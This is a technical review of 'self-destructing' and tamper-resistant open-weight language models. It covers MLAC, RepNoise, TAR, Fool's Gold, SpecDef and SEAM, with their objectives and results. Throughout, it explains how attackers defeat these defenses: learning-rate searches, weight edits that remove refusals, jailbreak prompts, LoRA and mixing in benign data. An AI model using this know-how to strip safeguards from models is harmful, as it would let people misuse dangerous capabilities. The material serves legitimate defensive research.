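Replay also can't create room in a full network. *Forgetting in Language Models* compares two versions of a model with six million parameters, both trained mainly on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The version trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The version trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full, so it got worse at English as it improved at Spanish. A stronger penalty preserved the model's English but stopped it from reaching the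 target in Spanish. Some small commercial models were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit may matter in practice, though nearly all of these experiments used very small models.

Replay can't reconcile tasks that require opposite things. Rolnick and colleagues' example is learning to drive on the right side of the road and on the left. The two-weight network has the same problem when the old loss is 5(a + b)². With 1% replay, training ends at a + b = 0.91 and an old loss of 4.1. With 50% replay, it ends at a + b = 0.09, which preserves the old skill but leaves the new one mostly unlearned. No share of replay both preserves the old skill and teaches the new one. Attackers can use replay too, so a defense built on forgetting would need this kind of conflict between harmful skills and general capability.

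## What a self-destructing model is, and the argument for building one

A self-destructing model should work normally and learn legitimate tasks, but nobody should be able to turn it into a model that is both harmful and capable.

To put this exactly, let θ be the released weights and f(θ) the weights after an attacker applies a training procedure f. Let h measure harmful skill and g general capability. The model is self-destructing if, for every procedure f that the attacker can afford,

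$$h(f(\theta))\le\varphi\quad\text{or}\quad g(f(\theta))\le\gamma$$

Here φ is the highest level of harmful skill the developer will tolerate, and γ is the capability level below which the model is useless to the attacker. The released model must also be about as capable as an undefended one, and it must learn legitimate tasks about as well, a property called selectivity.

A developer can satisfy the formula by blocking or by collapse. Blocking keeps h low, so the model never learns the harmful skill, or learns it too slowly to be worth the effort. Collapse lets h rise but makes g fall at the same time, so the attacker gets a model that no longer refuses but also can't write a sensible answer. Researchers call both "self-destructing", although only collapse relies on catastrophic forgetting.

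The term "self-destructing" also makes the collapse sound more permanent than it is. An attacker can keep a copy of the original model file, so a collapse wastes only one training run. The defense works only if every run within the attacker's budget fails.

### The original proposal

The term "self-destructing model" comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), published in 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI ethics. Henderson and colleagues reviewed existing ways to prevent misuse and found gaps in all of them. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model from scratch, but not to adapt one that is already available. Meta vetted people who requested its Llama model, but the model leaked anyway. Licenses restrain only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the parameters themselves needed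 a last line of defense.

Their aim was to make harmful fine-tuning so costly that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They therefore compared the released model with a network whose weights are random:

$$E_n(\theta)=\max_f M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_f M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big)$$

M is performance on the harmful task, D_n is a set of n training examples, and θ_r is the random weights. The attacker trains both networks with the best procedure they can find. Suppose that 50 examples bring an ordinary pretrained model to 85% accuracy and a random network to 60%. Pretraining then gives the attacker a 25-point advantage, which would be zero for an ideal self-destructing model. Henderson and colleagues also defined a similar measure for the computing power an attacker saves, but did not test it.

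Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), uses two nested loops. The inner loop simulates the attacker by training a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. It also tunes the copy's output layer and step size to make the attack as strong as possible. The outer loop then returns to the starting weights and changes them so that the same attack would have gone worse:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[L_{desired}(\theta)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}L_{harm}(\theta_k)\Big]$$

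θ_k stands for the copy's weights after k steps of the simulated attack. Because of the minus sign, the update raises the harmful loss that the attacker would have reached. The first term preserves a skill that the developer wants to keep.

On a yes/no task, a model can produce a very high loss by giving the wrong answer every time, but an attacker could recover the right answers by swapping yes and no. MLAC therefore recalibrates the attacked copy's output before computing the harmful loss.

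Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender, as a stand-in for systems that a government might use to pick out members of a minority. A randomly initialized network could learn gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, which left pretraining little room to help, so the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their." After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they simulated an attacker who tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the best. They repeated this search six times.

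The blocked model learned to identify gender about as well as a random network did, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of attack was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. With no simulated steps, the method reduces to an older one that removes information about gender from the released model's features, and this older method had no visible effect on the attacker. So at least in this test, the developer had to simulate the attack during training for the defense to work.

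This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it covers one tiny model and one harmful task, which the developer knew in advance and had data for. The blocked model learned professions from few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model could still learn other legitimate tasks. MLAC also does not train the model to lose its desired skill under attack, so this first self-destructing model is an example of blocking, despite its name.

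### Later work on blocking and collapse

Much of the later work on blocking is called "model immunization." *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines an immunized model as one that is difficult to fine-tune on a harmful task but not on others. The method is meant to slow the attacker by changing the curvature of the loss on the harmful task. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size, the squared distance to the solution after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value. After 100 steps, this bound is about 0.003% of the starting value if κ is 10, but still 99% if κ is 10,000.

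Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit, so training can be much faster. The two-weight network from earlier has curvatures of 10 and 0.1, so κ is 100. But if only the weight with curvature 10 is wrong, a single step of size 0.1 corrects it completely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also flatten the harmful loss around the released weights, so that the attacker's gradient starts small. They report that their models resisted harmful fine-tuning and largely kept their ability to learn other tasks. However, their theory covers only plain gradient descent. Adam scales up small gradients, so it could cross a flat region faster.

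*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) made collapse the goal. Its method, SEAM, makes the gradients of harmful and harmless data oppose each other. Wang, Zhu and Wang argue that Henderson and colleagues never coupled the harmful and harmless objectives, which left the model vulnerable to large learning rates or large amounts of harmful data. The methods CTRAP, SDD and TokenBuncher also try to make harmful training ruin the model's answers.

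### Unlearning, representation noising and tamper-resistant training

Several related defenses also change the weights before release, but they differ in what an attack should produce.

| Defense | Training before release | Intended result of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge | Usually not part of the training |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | Turns the internal features of harmful text into noise | A capable model that can't relearn the harm |
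| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | Makes a safeguard survive simulated attacks | A model that still has the safeguard |
| Self-destruction by collapse | Ties harmful learning to general capability | A model that is no longer useful |
| Fool's Gold | Links wrong answers to the removal of refusals | A capable model with unreliable harmful answers |

The literature does not always distinguish clearly between these defenses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, for example, discusses Henderson and colleagues' work together with RepNoise, as defenses that try to make harmful information hard to recover.

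Unlearning changes the knowledge in the released model, and most methods don't train against a later attack. According to Nguyen and colleagues, studies of these models' internals suggest that many methods only hide the knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly fine-tuning restores it. The test was the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons, where random guessing scores 25%. An unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B started at 20.4% and passed 60% after 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning, depending on the learning rate. Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B started at 48.2% and needed 10 to 93 steps, so unlearning delayed the attacker very little.

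RepNoise tries to remove the information more thoroughly. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model with a loss in three parts:

$$L_{RepNoise}=L_{harmless}+\alpha\,L_{noise}-\beta\,L_{harmful}$$

The first term of the loss preserves performance on harmless text. The last term is subtracted, so training makes harmful answers less likely. On its own, the last term mostly affects the layers nearest the output and leaves the features of harmful text intact in earlier layers. The noise term therefore measures how far those features are from random noise at each layer, and training reduces that distance.

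Before any attack, Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 0.05 on a measure of harmfulness, with or without RepNoise. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the score to between 0.72 and 0.74 without RepNoise, but only to 0.12 or 0.13 with it. The defense lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most two points, and the defended model learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original did. But the protection disappeared when the researchers froze the layers nearest the input during the defensive training. Higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, as could harmful questions from a different dataset.

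TAR is a closer relative of MLAC, because it also simulates attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has a safeguard and minimize

$$\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack}\big[L_{TR}(attack(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard has failed after a simulated attack, averaged over many attacks. The second preserves the model's ordinary performance and keeps its internal features close to their earlier values.

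MLAC raises the same loss that the attacker is trying to lower. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell again, so an attacker would only have had to keep training. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the attacked model to spread its predictions over many possible words. This eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

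Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The undefended model answered 70.5% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model protected by RMU, an unlearning method, averaged 64.9%. The TAR model also lost some ordinary ability, but this happened during the defense training, before release. TAR does not train the model to lose more ability when attacked, so it too is a form of blocking.

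### Fool's Gold

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes the attacker will succeed in removing the model's refusals. The defense tries instead to make the attacked model's harmful answers untrustworthy. During training, the method simulates a well-known weight edit that removes refusals, and teaches the edited model to give fluent, confident answers with a critical element wrong. Other parts of the loss keep the unedited model's refusals and ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

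In an experiment with a harmless marker phrase, training made a behavior appear almost only after the model was tampered with. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce the phrase on certain prompts while simulating the edit. The model then produced it in 0.55% of answers before the edit and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% before and 0.14% after. This is encouraging for building a self-destructing model, although a single known edit is much easier to simulate than every kind of fine-tuning an attacker might try.

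Seven of the eight models in the main test met the success criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw serious enough to make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defense. The defended models mostly kept their general capability. On a test of harmless laboratory protocols, for example, their accuracy after an attack was on average 2.9 percentage points lower than that of attacked models without the defense.

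A model protected by Fool's Gold therefore doesn't self-destruct in the sense of collapse. Whether the defense counts as blocking depends on how h measures harmful skill. The attack succeeds almost completely if h measures willingness to answer, but if h measures correct and usable answers, the defense blocks many of them. Attackers can still recover some by sampling repeatedly. With 64 answers per prompt, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 prompts on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B.

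Wrong answers can also be dangerous. A grader judged that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might be more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Someone who innocently uses a modified copy could also get false answers that sound confident.

### A model that can't learn anything

SpecDef, the method in Rosati and colleagues' 2026 paper, comes close to producing a model that learns nothing new, which would frustrate an attacker. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size is more than two divided by the largest curvature. SpecDef rewrites some of the weights to make the curvature very large, but leaves the model's outputs practically unchanged. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points. With a strong enough setting, every attempt to teach the model dangerous biology made it collapse within about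 ten steps, at all five learning rates. Rosati and colleagues follow Henderson and colleagues in counting such a collapse as a success for the defender.

But SpecDef reacts to any training data, including a company's customer service records. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) treats the ability to learn harmless tasks as optional, since a model without it is still protected. It also warns that if the model can't learn harmless tasks, people who only want to train it for those tasks will have a strong reason to undo the defense. Under the definition used here, SpecDef is not selective, so it produces an untrainable model rather than a self-destructing one.

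So researchers can't conclude much from a collapse under harmful training unless they also run the same training with harmless data. SpecDef's security is also limited. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore normal training speed, though this makes the model somewhat larger.

### A model that collapses only under careless training

Any model collapses if the learning rate is high enough, so a few ruined training runs don't show that a model is self-destructing. The formula covers every procedure the attacker can afford, so the defense fails if even one of them works. Suppose an attacker tries 50 settings, 49 runs collapse, and one produces a harmful and capable model. If each run costs 20 cents, about the price of the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the whole search costs $10.

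*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore recommends testing a range of learning rates, from ones too low to teach the model anything to ones high enough to ruin it. Testers should also try attacks designed by someone who knows how the defense works. They should put an undefended model through the same tests, because otherwise an ordinary training failure could look like a successful defense.

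The paper distinguishes between strong resistance, which holds however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance, which only has to outlast the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues consider attacks of around 500 steps and assume that the attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model. Someone with that much computing power could train a model of their own. A claim that a model is self-destructing therefore needs a stated attacker budget.

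### The argument in five premises

The case for building a self-destructing model starts from the fact that published weights can't be recalled. Developers may have a legal reason to want one too, since Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a company could be liable if people can easily adapt its model to cause foreseeable harm. The argument that collapse would help rests on five premises:

1. Causing the harm requires training the model's weights.
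2. The developer can tie learning the harmful skill to a loss of general capability.
3. People can still train the model for legitimate purposes without that loss.
4. The attacker can neither avoid the loss nor repair it.
5. The loss makes the attempt not worth its cost.

If all five premises hold, attackers gain little from the release, and everyone else keeps the benefits of open weights. Blocking needs some version of every premise except premise 2.

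Premise 1 often fails when the attacker only wants to remove refusals. In Russinovich's tests, simple prompts cut the refusal rate of a released Qwen3-14B model to 1.7% without changing its weights. Attackers can also edit the weights without training, and edited versions of nearly every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. Russinovich reports that attacks of this kind have already broken both TAR and SEAM. Premise 1 is more plausible for skills the model doesn't have yet. A self-destructing model could therefore do more to stop someone from teaching it a new dangerous skill than to protect knowledge it already has but refuses to share.

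Premise 2 goes against what usually happens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top. Harmful training also generalizes well. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful examples, its loss also fell on harmful examples that were not in the fine-tuning data. The developer would have to change this pattern for the kinds of data an attacker might use, most of which the developer will never see.

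Premise 3 is hardest to satisfy when the harmful and legitimate skills are nearly the same, as with finding security flaws. If the premise fails, the model may still be safe to publish, but it loses much of the value of being open-weight. RepNoise's results on five harmless tasks offer the premise some support, but RepNoise is a blocking method. A self-destructing model also has to leave harmless learning alone, and it has the added requirement of linking harmful learning to the general capability that legitimate users need.

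Premise 4 is difficult because the attacker acts after the defender. They can take smaller steps, train fewer weights or replay ordinary data to protect the model's general capability. They can also let the model collapse and then try to reverse the damage, which would take little training if the loss were only spurious forgetting.

Premise 5 depends on what else the attacker could do. Henderson and colleagues used training from scratch as the comparison, which is a very high bar for a large language model. A defense that falls well short of it could still stop people with little money or skill. But the attacker's real alternative is often another open-weight model. Henderson and colleagues note that attackers can get around restricted access by switching to an equally capable open model. They could avoid a self-destructing model the same way, so it would protect the public most if it were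 much more capable than every undefended model people can download.

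## Setting harmful and benign gradients against each other

*Self-Destructive Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, proposes SEAM, a method designed to make a model lose general capability when an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful data. Before release, the developer trains the model until its gradient on harmful data points roughly opposite to its gradient on benign (harmless) data. Fine-tuning that lowers the model's loss on harmful data should then also raise its loss on benign data.

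### The cosine between two gradients

The developer needs harmful requests with harmful answers, similar to what an attacker might use, and a set of ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. At each training step, SEAM computes the gradient g_h on the harmful set and g_b on the benign set, then lowers their cosine similarity:

$$L_{cos}(\theta)=\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

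The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. By the earlier expansion of the loss change, one attack step of size η changes the benign loss by about −η(g_h · g_b), so the benign loss rises whenever the cosine is negative.

For example, suppose the harmful gradient is g_h = (1, −2) and the benign gradient is g_b = (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, and their cosine is about −0.32. An attack step with step size 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, 0.2), which lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and raises the benign loss by about 0.1. If the benign gradient had the same length but pointed opposite to the harmful one, the benign loss would rise by about 0.32.

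### The unlearning and refusal terms

A short attack might end before it does much damage to the model. SEAM therefore also has an unlearning term, which raises the model's loss on the harmful answers. The attacker then needs more training steps, and each extra step should add to the damage.

Training could keep raising the harmful loss without limit and ruin the model before release. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the harmful loss, which scales down the gradient more as the loss grows. At a harmful loss of 10, the gradient is a tenth as large as it would be without the logarithm.

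Another term trains the model to answer the same harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. This term is mainly meant to preserve general capability, and Wang and colleagues found that refusals did this better than ordinary instructions. They think refusals counterbalance the unlearning term and keep the model's internal representations of harmful requests more stable. The refusals also help models that did not already refuse reliably.

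The full objective is

$$L(\theta)=L_{unlearn}(\theta)+\alpha L_{refuse}(\theta)+\beta L_{cos}(\theta)$$

with α = 1 and β = 0.01 in the main experiments. No term directly lowers the loss on benign data. That data enters only through the cosine.

### Training without the Hessian

To lower the cosine by gradient descent, the developer has to know how the two gradients change as the weights move, and this depends on curvature. The gradient of the cosine is

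$$\nabla L_{cos}=\frac{H_h\,\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{H_b\,\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert},\qquad \delta_h=\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_h,\quad \delta_b=\bar g_h-c\,\bar g_b$$

Here H_h and H_b are the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses, bars mark gradients scaled to length one, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The vector δ_h is the part of the benign direction perpendicular to the harmful gradient, and δ_b is the part of the harmful direction perpendicular to the benign gradient.

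The full Hessians are too large to compute, but the formula needs only the product of each one with a single vector, and two gradients are enough to estimate that:

$$H\delta\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

We move the weights a small distance ε along δ and divide the resulting change in the gradient by ε. In the earlier two-weight network, the old loss had a curvature of 10 in a. Moving a from 0.1 to 0.101 changes that part of the gradient from 1 to 1.01, and dividing 0.01 by 0.001 gives the curvature of 10. SEAM uses this estimate for both Hessians, so the cosine term takes four gradients per training step. In Wang and colleagues' timings, it roughly triples the training time, to about as much as TAR needs. The developer does this training only once.

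Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{M_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right)+O(\epsilon^2)$$

where M_h and M_b measure how fast the curvature itself changes nearby. If ε is large, the gradient at the shifted point reflects a different part of the loss surface. The bound favors a tiny ε, but it leaves out rounding. A computer stores gradients with limited precision, and the estimate divides any rounding error by ε. An error of 0.001 becomes an error of 1 when ε is 10⁻³ and 1,000 when ε is 10⁻⁶.

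In the experiments, too, the model either lost capability before any attack or self-destructed less strongly when ε was 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻² or higher. Wang and colleagues settled on 10⁻³.

### Results on Llama 2

The main experiments use the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The harmful set has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm, and the benign set has 4,000 examples from Alpaca. Training takes 500 steps. Capability is measured by the average score on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge, truthfulness and common sense, where random guessing would score roughly 25. The defense lowered this average only from 51.6 to 50.8.

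Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model at five learning rates on 1,000 harmful examples that the defense had not used. A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended: harmfulness / capability | SEAM: harmfulness / capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 / 51.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 / 50.6 | 3.1 / 42.7 |
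| 4 | 80.4 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 / 50.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and kept its capability at every learning rate. The SEAM model never became very harmful, because it blocked mild attacks and collapsed under strong ones. At 2.5 times the lowest rate, it still wrote fluent refusals, so the attack had mostly failed to teach it the harmful behavior. At the two highest rates, it collapsed. Sample answers at five times the lowest rate are strings of common words and punctuation.

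The classifier can mistake a word like "sure" for compliance, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers. GPT-4o rated at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers harmful after an attack, compared with 45% to 77% of the undefended model's.

To test SEAM against kinds of harm the developer did not foresee, Wang and colleagues built the defense with seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. At the four higher learning rates, harmfulness stayed at or below 1.5, and capability fell from 47.7 to 26.6 as the rate increased. At the lowest rate, harmfulness reached 11.7 and capability was 49.7.

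Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its capability exceeds 30. The mildest attack barely succeeded by that standard, while the undefended model reached 27.1. The test is also fairly easy, because all 14 categories come from one dataset with one style of question and answer.

### Which term protects the model

Removing one term at a time shows roughly what each term does. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to random guessing even before an attack. Attacks damaged capability less without the unlearning term, and hardly at all without the cosine term.

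A test that varies β, the weight on the cosine term, is more informative. In the table, the moderate and strong attacks use 2.5 and 5 times the lowest learning rate.

| β | Capability before attack | Moderate attack: harmfulness / capability | Strong attack: harmfulness / capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.9 | 3.3 / 48.7 | 67.5 / 47.3 |
| 0.001 | 51.3 | 3.1 / 43.1 | 0.0 / 25.1 |
| 0.01 | 50.9 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
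| 0.1 | 48.4 | 4.3 / 42.6 | 1.5 / 24.2 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 3.0 / 42.3 | 0.0 / 25.5 |

With the cosine term almost switched off, the moderate attack still failed, apparently because the unlearning and refusal terms were enough to stop it. But the strong attack produced a harmful model that kept most of its capability, which is what the attacker wants. The cosine term therefore seems to matter mainly when the defense fails to block an attack. A larger β did not improve the protection, and it reduced the model's capability before release.

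### Mixed harmful and benign data

Wang and colleagues also tested something close to replay by mixing BeaverTails examples into Alpaca and running the moderate attack on the mixture.

| Harmful share of the data | Undefended: harmfulness / capability | SEAM: harmfulness / capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 / 51.2 | 4.0 / 51.5 |
| 1% | 12.6 / 51.2 | 5.5 / 51.2 |
| 5% | 27.5 / 53.2 | 5.5 / 52.6 |
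| 10% | 50.9 / 51.9 | 9.1 / 50.7 |
| 20% | 76.6 / 51.5 | 9.5 / 50.8 |

The SEAM model's capability score was 50.9 before the attack and between 50.7 and 52.6 after it, with no clear downward trend as the share of harmful data grew. The SEAM paper nevertheless describes the result as a graceful loss of capability that grows with that share. A 20% share was enough to make the undefended model harmful, but the SEAM model's harmfulness stayed below 10. Since its capability didn't collapse, something else must have kept its harmfulness low.

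The unlearning and refusal terms are the most likely explanation, since they stopped the moderate attack almost by themselves in the test with different values of β. The opposed gradients may have helped in another way, because training on benign data raises the harmful loss, just as training on harmful data raises the benign loss. In the example with g_h = (1, −2) and g_b = (1, 1), a mixture with 20% harmful data has the gradient (1, 0.4). A step of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by only 0.02, compared with 0.1 if the two gradients were perpendicular and kept their lengths.

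But the benign loss also falls by 0.14 in this example. When the attacker trains on both kinds of data, opposed gradients slow the attack without forcing the attacker to choose between harm and capability. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the mixed-data test without the cosine term, so we can't tell from their results how much this slowing contributed. They also tested mixtures only under the moderate attack. Blocking was enough against that attack, but it failed against the strong one when the cosine term was almost off.

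The first row shows the moderate attack's training procedure run on entirely harmless data, and capability did not fall. With entirely harmful data, it fell to 42.7, so the damage is selective at this learning rate. The paper has no matching harmless-data row for the higher rates, where the model collapses.

### Other attacks and attempts at repair

In a related test, Wang and colleagues kept all the harmful data but also rewarded the model for doing well on Alpaca. Capability ended between 42.9 and 44.6, slightly better than the 42.7 without the reward, and harmfulness ended between 5.5 and 9.4. This time the attacker lost some capability, though far less than in a collapse, and most of the protection again seems to come from blocking. Three of the four harmfulness scores are identical to those in the mixed-data test, and the fourth differs by 0.1. Two different attacks would be unlikely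 to match this closely by chance, so both tests are worth repeating.

LoRA attacks gave a similar picture. Harmfulness stayed between 5.1 and 8.6, while capability stayed between 43.6 and 48.6.

Long attacks at learning rates well below the lowest one in the main table provide the best evidence that collapse isn't simply a result of high learning rates. Three of the six runs ended with capability around 25 and no harmfulness, and the other three with capability between 39.2 and 45.5 and harmfulness between 6.3 and 9.9. The lower learning rates delayed the collapse but did not always prevent it. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an undefended model trained for just as long, which would have been a useful comparison.

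Some other variations changed the amount of damage without producing a harmful model. Freezing the middle layers during the strong attack left capability at 37.3 instead of 25.8. Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients made little difference. When an attacker tried to undo the opposition between the gradients during training, the model collapsed at a lower learning rate than before.

SEAM gave almost no protection against an edit that removes refusals without training. The edit succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Additional training on more varied refusals lowered the edit's success rate to 36%.

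Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, using benign data, harmful data or an equal mixture. Its capability score rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. This damage looks very different from the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues reversed with a little training. Wang and colleagues conclude that a full repair might take as much compute as training from scratch, but they report only one learning rate and one kind of recovery training. An attacker who kept the original model file would not need to repair the collapsed one.

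### Harmless fine-tuning and over-refusal

After fine-tuning on four legitimate tasks, the SEAM model scored 94.4 on sentiment (94.0 for the undefended model), 89.7 on sorting news articles (90.0), 17.3 on grade-school math (18.8) and 43.7 on following instructions (40.4). On exam questions in math and logic, medicine, and law and politics, the two models scored within 1.4 points of each other.

These scores show that the model can learn a new task, but not whether it loses other abilities in the process, which is how a badly aimed trap would hurt an ordinary user. The first row of the mixed-data table suggests that it keeps them, but that row uses Alpaca, which was also the benign dataset in the defense. Replacing Alpaca with math problems in the defense gave similar protection, so the choice of benign data may not matter much.

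A harder case is harmless data that looks harmful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 2,000 sensitive but legitimate requests with helpful answers.

| | Undefended: before / after | SEAM: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests refused | 24% / 14% | 16% / 8% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 100% / 90% | 100% / 98% |
| Capability | 51.6 / 52.6 | 50.8 / 52.4 |

The SEAM model refused fewer safe requests than the undefended model, both before and after benign fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning removed almost none of its safeguards. This is good for ordinary users, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that SEAM degrades a model only when the training is harmful. The fine-tuning used LoRA, and even harmful training with LoRA lowered the SEAM model's capability by only a few points.

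### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine measures only the angle between the gradients, while the damage also depends on their lengths. If the benign gradient in the example shrinks from (1, 1) to (0.01, 0.01), the cosine stays at −0.32, but the benign loss rises by only 0.001 instead of 0.1. Benign gradients tend to be small in a well-trained model, so even a perfect cosine could mean very little damage, at least at first. A small benign gradient also loosens the error bound, because its length is in the denominator.

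SEAM may partly avoid this problem. It never trains the model to do well on its benign set, so nothing in the objective keeps the gradient on that set small. Wang and colleagues plot gradients from several parts of the network, and the plots' scales are about two to five times as wide for the SEAM model as for the undefended one. The gradients may therefore have grown during the defense, although the plots don't show their lengths.

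The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step, so its first step in the example would be about (−0.1, 0.1), and the slope term for the benign loss would be zero instead of 0.1. The angle also depends on how the model is parameterized. SEAM's collapses happened under AdamW, a common version of Adam, so the angle at release probably doesn't fully explain them.

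Curvature could account for the rest, since the benign gradient can grow as the weights move, as the old gradient did in the two-weight network. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues report the gradients of the released model but not how the angle between them changes during an attack. The test with noisy gradients suggests that SEAM doesn't need the gradients to be exactly opposed.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) call this kind of method a "coupling trap" in *A Few Steps Further*, a survey and test of defenses. They point out that nothing enforces the coupling after release. The developer sets the angle between the gradients at one point in parameter space, and the attacker moves away from that point with the first step. SEAM was not among the six defenses they tested, so they don't show whether this problem undermines it in practice.

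### Other models and independent tests

SEAM reduced capability more on newer models. Wang and colleagues chose the defense's learning rate separately for each of four models, and capability fell by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B, 2.6 on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.8 on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. They then attacked each model at the same five learning rates as before. They counted two of the 20 attacks as successful, one on each Llama model, with harmfulness of 17.5 and 12.6. The undefended versions reached 77.4 and 78.0, so SEAM still substantially reduced harmfulness in those cases.

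Other teams had less success with SEAM. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with it. After harmful fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 73.4% of test requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. They don't report the model's capability after this attack, but a collapsed model could hardly have given so many harmful answers. Before any attack, the defense had lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 63.0 and raised its refusals of harmless instructions from 0.1% to 2.6%.

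*Token Buncher* (2025), which presents a rival defense, reports that SEAM causes an even larger loss of ability. Before any attack, SEAM lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school math from 89.4 to 36.4. Wang and colleagues had measured a much smaller loss on the same model, but they used multiple-choice tests, which can miss damage to a model's ability to write out an answer. After harmful reinforcement learning, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to 35% to 43% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 43% to 46% for the undefended model. SEAM trains models to resist only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

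Neither comparison is quite fair to SEAM. Kuo and colleagues trained it on a different dataset and for 2,000 steps instead of 500, and the tests in *Token Buncher* used default settings, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned theirs. Still, a developer would want a defense that works when the dataset or settings change. On this evidence, SEAM may need careful tuning for each model, and the original results probably show close to its best performance.

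Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. SEAM needs a benign dataset, and they don't know which one would make the self-destruction strongest. They lacked the computing power to try it on very large models, and the largest they tested has 8 billion parameters. They tested only a few attacks tailored to SEAM, and they leave to future work attacks that teach the model a specific harmful task while preserving its capabilities.

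## Training a model to collapse, degrade or turn noisy under harmful training

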